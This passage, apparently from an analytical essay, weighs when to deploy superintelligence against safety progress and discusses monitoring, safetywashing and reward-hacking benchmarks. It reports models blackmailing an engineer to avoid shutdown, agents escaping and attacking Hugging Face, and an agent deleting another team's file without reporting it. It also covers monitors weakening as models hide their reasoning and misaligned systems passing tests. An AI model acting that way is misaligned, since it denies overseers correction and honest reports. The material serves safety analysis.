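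Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", since the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. He had titled his own tables of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk", so he is partly responsible for the misreading. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. That reply is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that average life expectancy leaves out much of what people care about.

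### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when alignment research has made a launch safer. Suppose that the risk is *P*₀ today and falls to *P*₀*e*^(−*rt*) after *t* years, and that people die at a rate *m* while they wait. The chance that someone lives to see the launch and that it goes well is

*e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*₀*e*^(−*rt*))

When the current risk is *P*, a little more waiting improves the chance of a safe launch at the rate *rP*, but costs *m*(1 − *P*) because some people die first. The two are equal when

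*P* = *m*/(*m* + *r*)

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls to that level. The next table shows how long to wait if the risk starts at 50%. A death rate of 2.5% a year corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The 0.1% rate better fits a view that counts future generations, for whom the main danger of waiting is that some other disaster ends civilization.

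| Yearly danger while waiting (*m*) | *r* = 1% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Launch now | About 9 years | About 3 years |
| 0.1% | About 170 years | About 39 years | About 6 years |

In the top row, the wait is longest at a moderate rate of progress, because people soon have most of the safety they can get if the risk falls very fast, and would die before waiting did them much good if it falls very slowly. With *r* at 10%, people who face the higher danger launch when the risk is down to 20%, while those who face the lower danger wait until it is down to 1%.

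This simple rule ignores the value of life before the launch. Bostrom includes it, so his launch comes when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which means waiting slightly longer. His results include these:

| Fall in risk each year | 5% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
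| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A commenter who recalculated the table found that it should be 31.4, which agrees with the formula.)

Launching at the best time in this model can still be very dangerous. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people wait more than nine years and then launch with a risk of nearly 20%. If it falls by 5% a year, they launch when the risk is 32%.

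The model can also support very long waits for pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares. Bostrom calculates that with a 99% risk and no safety progress, people should never launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, they should wait about 36 years. So someone who is pessimistic enough about alignment can accept Bostrom's person-affecting standard and still reach something like the solve-first view.

If this year's people want to wait three years before launch, next year's should want to wait only two, because the rule sets a level of risk and a year of progress brings the risk closer to it. One commenter worried that next year's people would also want to wait three years, so the launch date would keep receding. That could still happen if people procrastinate, like Bostrom's example of a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

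### Impatience, quality of life and caution

In these results, a year of life in the thirty-first century counts as much as next year, but many people care less about the distant future. If future years are discounted by 3% a year, 40 expected years of life are worth about 18, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%.

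The next table shows how Bostrom's further assumptions change the wait when the risk starts at 50%. Each column keeps the previous column's assumptions.

| Fall in risk each year | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Never | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
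| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The other assumptions hardly matter when alignment research is quick, but when it is slow they can turn an immediate launch into a wait of decades or rule out a launch altogether. Bostrom says his basic result survives changes in these assumptions, which is fair for the lower rows but less so for the upper ones.

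Improving the quality of life after launch shortens the wait only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people would still want to reach it alive, so they would wait while the risk was falling fast enough. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula then simplifies to *m*/(*m* + *r*). Discounting the future makes people wait longer if they expect only a longer life, but makes them want to launch sooner if they expect a far better one.

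The last column adjusts for risk aversion. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In his standard version, the value of a person's remaining life is proportional to the number of years left, discounted and adjusted for quality, raised to the power of 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss, but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for a 60% chance of doubling those adjusted years. Many people would surely refuse that too. Bostrom bases the exponent on research in health economics, but people's choices about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to what they would risk for centuries of life.

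### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and get its help instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. After the burst, he expects diminishing returns. In his illustration, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that.

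Suppose that such a system is five years away, and that the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until the system arrives. Bostrom calculates that people should pause for 1.3 years once it arrives, just long enough to get through the two fast stages. He also calculates that if they could have the system immediately, they should take it and launch after the same 1.3-year pause. They would get the benefits after 1.3 years instead of 6.3, but the risk at launch would be about 26% instead of about 20%.

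Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before full deployment. He offers it as a possible practical implication and says the models alone do not support any particular policy.

The advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration. He also assumes that the burst would be just as large if people skipped the five years of preparation. That seems optimistic, since researchers who had spent those years developing tests and theories would probably make better use of the new system.

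Self-improving AI may be dangerous even before its release. A system that helps with safety research is already deployed inside the laboratory, where it can influence its successor or escape, as OpenAI's agents did. A pause before release gives little protection against a disaster that has already begun, and competitors may not leave time to pause.

In a more elaborate model, people don't know how risky the system is and learn about it from tests. A system with a risk of 30% fails each test with a probability of 30%. People do better if they let the results determine the launch date, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails, than if they fix the date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk.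 But the model assumes that test results reflect the system's actual risk. A misaligned system that recognized a test could pass every time, leading people to launch it early without noticing the danger.

### Whose interests count

The best launch date varies even among people alive today. If the risk again starts at 50% and *r* is 10%, the simple rule implies that someone with about ten years left to live should want to launch now, while someone with seventy should want to wait about 14 years. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Grandparents might prefer delay for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, since young people also love their parents and grandparents.

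This calculation leaves out people who don't exist yet, though Bostrom's earlier work emphasized them. He summarizes his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* as showing that, on an impersonal standard, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. For example, if a good future would last a billion years, delaying it by ten million years would lose 1% of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it made extinction just over one percentage point less likely.

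Other models that Bostrom reviews also take this wider view. Binder's 2021 model weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk of another catastrophe before launch. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the rate of risk from other catastrophes, which is the rule *m*/(*m* + *r*). In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction while people use it. How long they should use it depends greatly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. Jones finds that they should tolerate far more total risk if AI also lowers death rates, so longer life matters a great deal in his model, as it does in Bostrom's.

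An older calculation on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, gives a rough estimate of extinction risks other than AI. It uses a survey from a conference at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, with 5 percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, they come to about 0.16 points a year. Getting safe superintelligence a year sooner would avoid that much risk, so hurrying would increase the total risk if it raised the risk from AI from 5% to more than about 5.2%.

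*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delaying AI tends to reduce the total risk of extinction when the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to increase it when the risk from AI is smaller. This is a useful rough guide, but the effect of delay also depends on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk from AI is 25% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, a year's delay lowers it by 2.5 percentage points, many times the risk that other dangers add in that year. If research doesn't reduce the risk from AI, waiting has no benefit, however large that risk is.

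*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* rejects the impersonal standard because only short-term consequences can be predicted reliably. It argues that policies should therefore not do great harm to people alive today for the sake of speculative benefits in the far future. But the long-term effects of extinction are unusually predictable. As the commenter habryka pointed out to Bostrom, if all of a country's citizens die, the country still won't exist in a hundred years.

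Habryka called the person-affecting standard "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He added that it can be useful to work out the implications of a moral position that philosophers take seriously. Another commenter cited surveys by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But most people's views probably fall somewhere in the wide range between ignoring future people and counting them equally.

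A calculation in the same discussion shows that even a little concern for future generations would make people wait much longer. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people who cared only about themselves would do best in Bostrom's model to wait 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. With the same small sacrifice, people would not launch immediately in any of the cases in Bostrom's basic table, and they would wait at least four years longer in every case. This is a serious weakness in the case for hurry, because the calculation keeps all his other assumptions.

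In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores what they want. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would not even say 1% and would find the question absurd. Jan Kulveit similarly argued in the forum discussion that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and perhaps want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting standard is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible moral view.

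Häggström also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses the operation and is the only one who dies if it fails, but a few companies could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Häggström would require the agreement of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". When Kulveit raised the question of who decides, Bostrom answered that a patient also benefits from an analysis of the risks before choosing, and that people can study the consequences of a decision regardless of who should make it. That answer defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result without asking.

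Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom states his assumptions openly, starting in the title, and repeatedly warns against drawing policy from them. But he concludes without qualification that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". In the forum version of his paper, he calls it "plausible" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version on his website he calls this "clear", though the evidence he gives better supports "plausible".

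### Long life with and without superintelligence

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that aligned superintelligence would cure ageing for everyone. If it had only a 10% chance of doing so and otherwise left lifespans as they are, life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, the tolerable risk would be about 25%. Bostrom's argument therefore holds even with a good deal of doubt about whether it would cure ageing, but only because a small chance of a very large gain in lifespan raises the average so much. Someone who distrusts that kind of reasoning will find the 97% less convincing.

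One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. The average lifespan would hardly change, and almost everyone else would face the risk of the launch without gaining any extra years. Bostrom's models assume that everyone benefits, and he leaves most questions about distribution to other work.

Bostrom also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Another commenter feared that a powerful few might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good. People would then risk losing 1,440 years' worth of well-being to gain 1,360, so they would need a better than 51% chance of success, compared with 3% in Bostrom's basic model. Such outcomes may be unlikely, but even a modest chance of them matters. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not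 kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment.

People might also learn to live much longer without superintelligence. If there were a one in five chance that people now alive would reach 1,400 years this way, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 78%. The effect on timing could be greater. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because no more people would die during that wait than would die now during a delay of less than ten years.

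Critics complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely longevity medicine is to advance. He agreed that such advances would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that progress had been slow so far. Some critics also mentioned cryonics, the practice of preserving people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. If it works, those who die during a delay might not be lost. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods are good enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

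AI well short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which could give people some of the benefit without the gamble of building a superintelligence. Slow clinical trials would delay new treatments whichever kind of AI helped develop them, so they aren't a reason to prefer one route over the other.

### Safety from time or from effort

In all these models the risk falls over time, but in practice it falls only if researchers do the work of alignment. How much they achieve depends on how many of them there are, what they know and what systems they can study, so the rate *r* is partly a choice.

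In the earlier case, the risk starts at 50%, people face a 2.5% yearly chance of death and *r* is 10%. If they launch immediately, each has a 50% chance of living to see a safe launch. If they wait for the best moment, the chance is about 64%. If more effort doubles *r* to 20%, the chance rises to about 74% and the best wait falls from about nine years to seven and a half. Faster alignment research makes the launch both safer and earlier, so people impatient for the benefits have as much reason to fund it as people who fear the risks.

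A delay without safety progress is harmful on the person-affecting standard, because people die in the meantime and the launch is no safer. The risk could even rise, for example if better chips made it easier for careless developers to build the same system. The value of a delay therefore depends on what researchers can learn during it from the systems they already have.

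## Whether safety progress needs capability progress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks researchers would have had no good use for the pause in AI development that people called for in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei now wants to slow capability progress because researchers can learn a great deal from present models, and an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

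If people can learn to align strong systems only by studying fairly strong ones, they have to build some before they can finish the work, which is a problem for the view that alignment must be solved first. But stronger models can also break safety methods that used to work, and some safety methods make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Other safety work, such as mathematical theory, may not need new models at all.

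### Models worth studying

The best evidence for Amodei's claim is a fault that weaker models could not have shown. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this behaviour in the Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training. The vast majority of that training was ordinary conversation, which was enough while people mostly used the models to chat, but not once the models could use other software and act by themselves. Someone might have predicted this fault in 2021, but could not have measured it or tested a remedy.

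Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on this kind of learning. It assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research. If so, developers can test their methods on each new model and need to plan only for the next few steps in scale. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these steps could come very quickly if AI speeds up research.

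Taken alone, the argument could justify putting off a pause forever, since next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. It needs an upper limit, a point where watching models fail becomes too dangerous a way to learn from them. Amodei thinks this point is close, because a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, the period in which models are both informative and fairly safe to study may last only two or three years in all.

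Amodei also runs a company that sold models during the years when, according to this argument, pausing would have been pointless. That conclusion was convenient for his company, though the argument may still be correct.

### Work that could have started earlier

An extra year can help with slower work, such as building an inspectorate, even if it is useless for experiments. The outside evaluators whom Amodei now wants inside every leading AI company need training, legal powers and some practice. METR's team had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Suppose that dangerous systems will arrive in 2030, and that a proper inspectorate takes eight years to build, starting in 2023. It would be ready in 2031, a year late. A one-year pause would fix this equally well in 2023 or 2027, because the time needed to build the inspectorate doesn't depend on how strong the models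 are during the pause.

Amodei could reply that institutions depend on capability too, and this is partly true. It is hard to write rules for inspecting agents before any exist, and hard to interest a parliament in accidents that haven't happened. But training people, improving computer security and giving an agency the power to ask questions depend less on capability. The argument from weak models shows that a year now is worth more than a year in 2023, though a year in 2023 could still have been useful.

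Theoretical work is the clearest example of safety progress that doesn't need capability progress. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found the Löbian obstacle in 2013 without experimenting on any AI system, and a proof about all agents of a certain kind would cover agents far too dangerous to test. Such work takes years and is difficult to speed up. As with the proofs about agents that preserve their goals, trained networks rarely meet its assumptions.

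Theory may also depend on capability more than it seems to. In 1824, more than a century after Savery's steam pump, Sadi Carnot published a good theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. He had working engines to think about, and later engineers, including Rudolf Diesel, used his theory to design better ones. A theory of how networks generalize might develop in a similar way. Pachocki doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, and anyone who had such a theory could use it to train more capable models as well as better-behaved ones.

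Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, have turned from seeking deep understanding to nearer-term goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems where experiments show whether a method helps. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

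Shah and colleagues prefer rough methods that people can use now because methods with general theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. They think very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. These decisions are therefore not necessarily evidence that theory has failed. If the reason not to rely on theory is that time is short, theoretical research is among the things that would benefit most from a long delay.

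### Safety methods that help AI sell

Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. One example is training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers who cared about safety developed the method to convey goals that nobody could write down. It also turned erratic text generators into assistants that people would pay for.

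OpenAI measured the effect in its 2022 paper on the InstructGPT models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training also made the models somewhat worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax" and found that mixing in some of the original training material reduced it.

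The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system aligned. If a careless version of a product is worth 100 to customers and the aligned version is worth 90 at the same cost, the tax is 10%. A company with a close rival may decide not to accept that loss, which is why many safety researchers want methods with a low tax. Training from human feedback had a negative tax overall, meaning developers gained more than they gave up, and companies adopted it without needing to be persuaded.

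A negative tax also has a drawback, because a safety method that makes AI more valuable attracts money and customers, and stronger systems then arrive sooner. Critics say safety research has advanced capabilities this way for years. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) include a version of this criticism in *Safetywashing*, among other arguments for and against alignment research, but they trust none of these arguments without measurements. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences partly means training it to be smarter.

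Defenders can answer that every company wanted a useful assistant and somebody would soon have found the method anyway. This is plausible, but it would mean that safety researchers deserve little credit for the better-behaved models as well as little blame for the speed-up. A better answer is that the method also helped later safety work, because a model that follows instructions is much easier to study and correct than one that continues text unpredictably. We still need to find out whether the method helped safety more than it shortened the time available, and I know of no measurement that settles this.

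### Choosing what to speed up

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom proposed differential development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons, and speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines and sensors. He reasoned that people may not be able to stop a dangerous technology, but they can often influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom restated the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued for speeding up defensive technologies in particular.

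For AI, the standard is whether a piece of work helps safety catch up. Suppose that alignment methods will be ready in ten years and dangerous systems in eight, a gap of two years. The following projects each bring the methods forward by one year:

| Effect on dangerous systems | Methods ready in | Dangerous systems in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 8 years | 1 year |
| 3 months sooner | 9 years | 7.75 years | 1.25 years |
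| 1 year sooner | 9 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 18 months sooner | 9 years | 6.5 years | 2.5 years |

All four are safety research, but the last makes people less safe. Safety work that also helps capability can still be worth doing, depending partly on how much it helps.

The main difficulty is knowing the sizes in advance. Defence is a good example. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI, by securing computer systems and stopping rogue agents. Although this resembles differential development, a model that can find security flaws in a network is also useful to attackers. It protects people only if defenders get it first and act faster.

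### When models stop thinking in words

Pachocki's other example of intertwined progress is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts while it works on a problem, and an automated monitor reads this "chain of thought" and flags anything that looks harmful. Much of what METR learned about the Hugging Face attack came from chains of thought.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to read models' reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity". The group included Pachocki and others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* attributes the opportunity to luck, because AI might have developed so that models reasoned only in numbers nobody could read. People would then have had to judge models by their behaviour, without seeing their goals, beliefs and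 plans.

This method depended on capability progress, since there was no reasoning to read before there were reasoning models. To keep the reasoning honest, OpenAI has tried to reward models only for their results, not for their reasoning. If a model writes "I could just delete the failing test" and then does so, penalizing the sentence may teach it to omit the sentence and still delete the test. Shah and colleagues give the same warning about using any monitor as a training signal. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning presentable.

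By September 2026, Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the private reasoning is no longer clearly separate from supervised text. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They have also become much smarter even when they don't write their reasoning down. Lindsey describes the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

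Pachocki also says that Astra is significantly better aligned than Sol. This could be true even if monitoring has become less reliable, but it would be harder to establish. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an old model's misbehaviour and 60% of a new one's. If each model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, the monitor will report 9 cases for the old model and 6 for the new one. The new model will look a third better without having improved. OpenAI has other evidence, such as tests of what the models do, so this is not a reason to dismiss its claim. But a falling count of bad thoughts is weaker evidence of better alignment than it was two years ago.

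These problems may not be permanent. Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of training will keep the reasoning readable, and wants to combine monitors of the text with monitors that look directly at activity inside the network, which Lindsey's team is working on. But these fixes also take time. If the length of the tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 22-fold in 18 months, the end of the period in which Lindsey's team hopes its work will be useful. By the time a monitor designed for today's models is ready, the models may be very different.

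### Safety tests that measure capability

It would help to know how often safety improves simply because models become more capable. Ren and colleagues tried to measure this in 2024, when the models were much weaker than today's. Their method had three steps:

1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of capability, such as mathematics, common sense and medical questions, and put all the tests on the same scale.
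2. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of all the variation, and a model's position on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety test, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the rankings. Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% if the two orders are identical, 0% if they have no tendency to agree and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

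For comparison, the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 82%. The average correlation between capability tests was about 68%. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

| What a good score is supposed to mean | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
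| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treats different groups of people alike | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
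| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its score on these tests by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing". They also criticize researchers who describe ordinary capability work as safety work to please funders, and the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

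Sometimes the fault lies in how a test calculates its score. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A weaker model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the weaker one gets a much worse score. In language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that leaves out this effect.

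Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave alone whatever will improve with scale and work on problems that will persist or get worse. That seems sensible, provided that the improvement goes far enough. But they go too far in concluding that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to research. Their "alignment" tests measure how much people or an AI judge like a chatbot's answers, and a model could please everyone in a conversation and still have bad aims. They concede that if the dangerous cases persist in stronger models, these tests fail to capture them. The results are a good reason to distrust the tests, but they provide little evidence about whether more capable models are better aligned.

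The negative correlations in the table deserve more attention than the paper gives them in its discussion of "low" correlations. Where the correlation was −50% or −67%, stronger models tended to behave worse. These results are the most worrying if the aim is safety and not just a clean measurement.

### Similar strength, different behaviour

More recent tests measure whether agents cheat when they can. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's test of "reward hacking" gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they fool the scoring, defeat the purpose of the task or cross a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting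 the deletion.

The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others come from the tracker itself.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
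| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Astra and Neon both belong to the newest generation of models, and Gray Swan lists them one day apart, but Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra. Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, cheated about as rarely as Astra. The cheating rate seems to depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

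A correlation across models shows how well one score predicts another, but not what would happen to a particular model if its developer made it more capable, because the models also differ in their makers, training data, budgets and dates. If the company with the most chips also has the best safety team, its models will be both capable and well behaved, even if capability does nothing for behaviour. A correlation near zero can also mislead, because capability might help a model understand what its user wants and equally help it find ways to cheat, and the two effects could cancel out.

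OpenAI's low rates have several possible explanations. Its alignment training may be better. It may also have trained its models hard against this kind of cheating after the embarrassment of July, with little effect on their other behavior. Or its models may recognize more often when they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which prevents a company from training on those questions but not on similar ones.

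The figures also leave out cheating that goes unnoticed. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute counted cheating with an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning and actions. It treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases. Such a monitor will probably miss more if models put less of their reasoning into words.

### Changing only the training

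An experiment can separate these explanations by training copies of one model differently and comparing them. Kutasov and colleagues did this mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older and smaller model than Anthropic's best. They measured how often each version committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional situations designed to elicit such behavior. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

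| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of direct examples and worked as well, though the advice was about a person facing the temptation, not the AI. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Training on cases like the test lowered the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it leaves most of the misalignment in place and makes it harder to detect. The Gray Swan figures can't show which kind of improvement OpenAI has made.

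Other work at Anthropic suggests the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their "spec", the description of how they should behave, before alignment training began. Two models given identical alignment training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which spec they had read about.

In these experiments, alignment improved while the underlying model stayed the same. That supports Amodei's belief that researchers could make good use of a year with the models they have. It also supports his doubts about 2023, because the advice method needed a capable model to write the training answers. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles. A model trained on the first drafts misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training.

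The improvements may not survive all of a model's later training. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the benefits of reading about the principles survived further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks that trained the model to be harmless. A harder trial would use the difficult goals that companies set to raise capability, because Pachocki thinks models trained on them learn to distort good-sounding thoughts to get results. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

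Lindsey, writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, is less encouraging, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training barely generalized. They had to try many versions to find one that did, and they don't fully understand why it works. They have used their methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models grow. A laboratory that takes a year to align its present model will therefore have to find out how much of that work it must repeat for the next one.

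## Whether AI can do the alignment research

A laboratory that has to repeat much of its alignment work for each new model could save time by having AI do it. Conitzer says this idea is popular among safety-minded people in and around the leading companies. The step-by-step view nearly requires using AI this way.

### Each generation helps to align the next

In 2023, Jan Leike's team at OpenAI set out to solve alignment for superintelligence. Leike told the podcast AXRP that they wanted to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that one reason for optimism was that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. The clearest example is factoring a huge number, because finding the factors is much harder than multiplying them to check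 the answer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a general version of the plan:

1. People confirm that the first AI researcher, generation 0, is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Many copies of generation 0 work with human researchers on ways to align generation 1 and to test whether they have succeeded.
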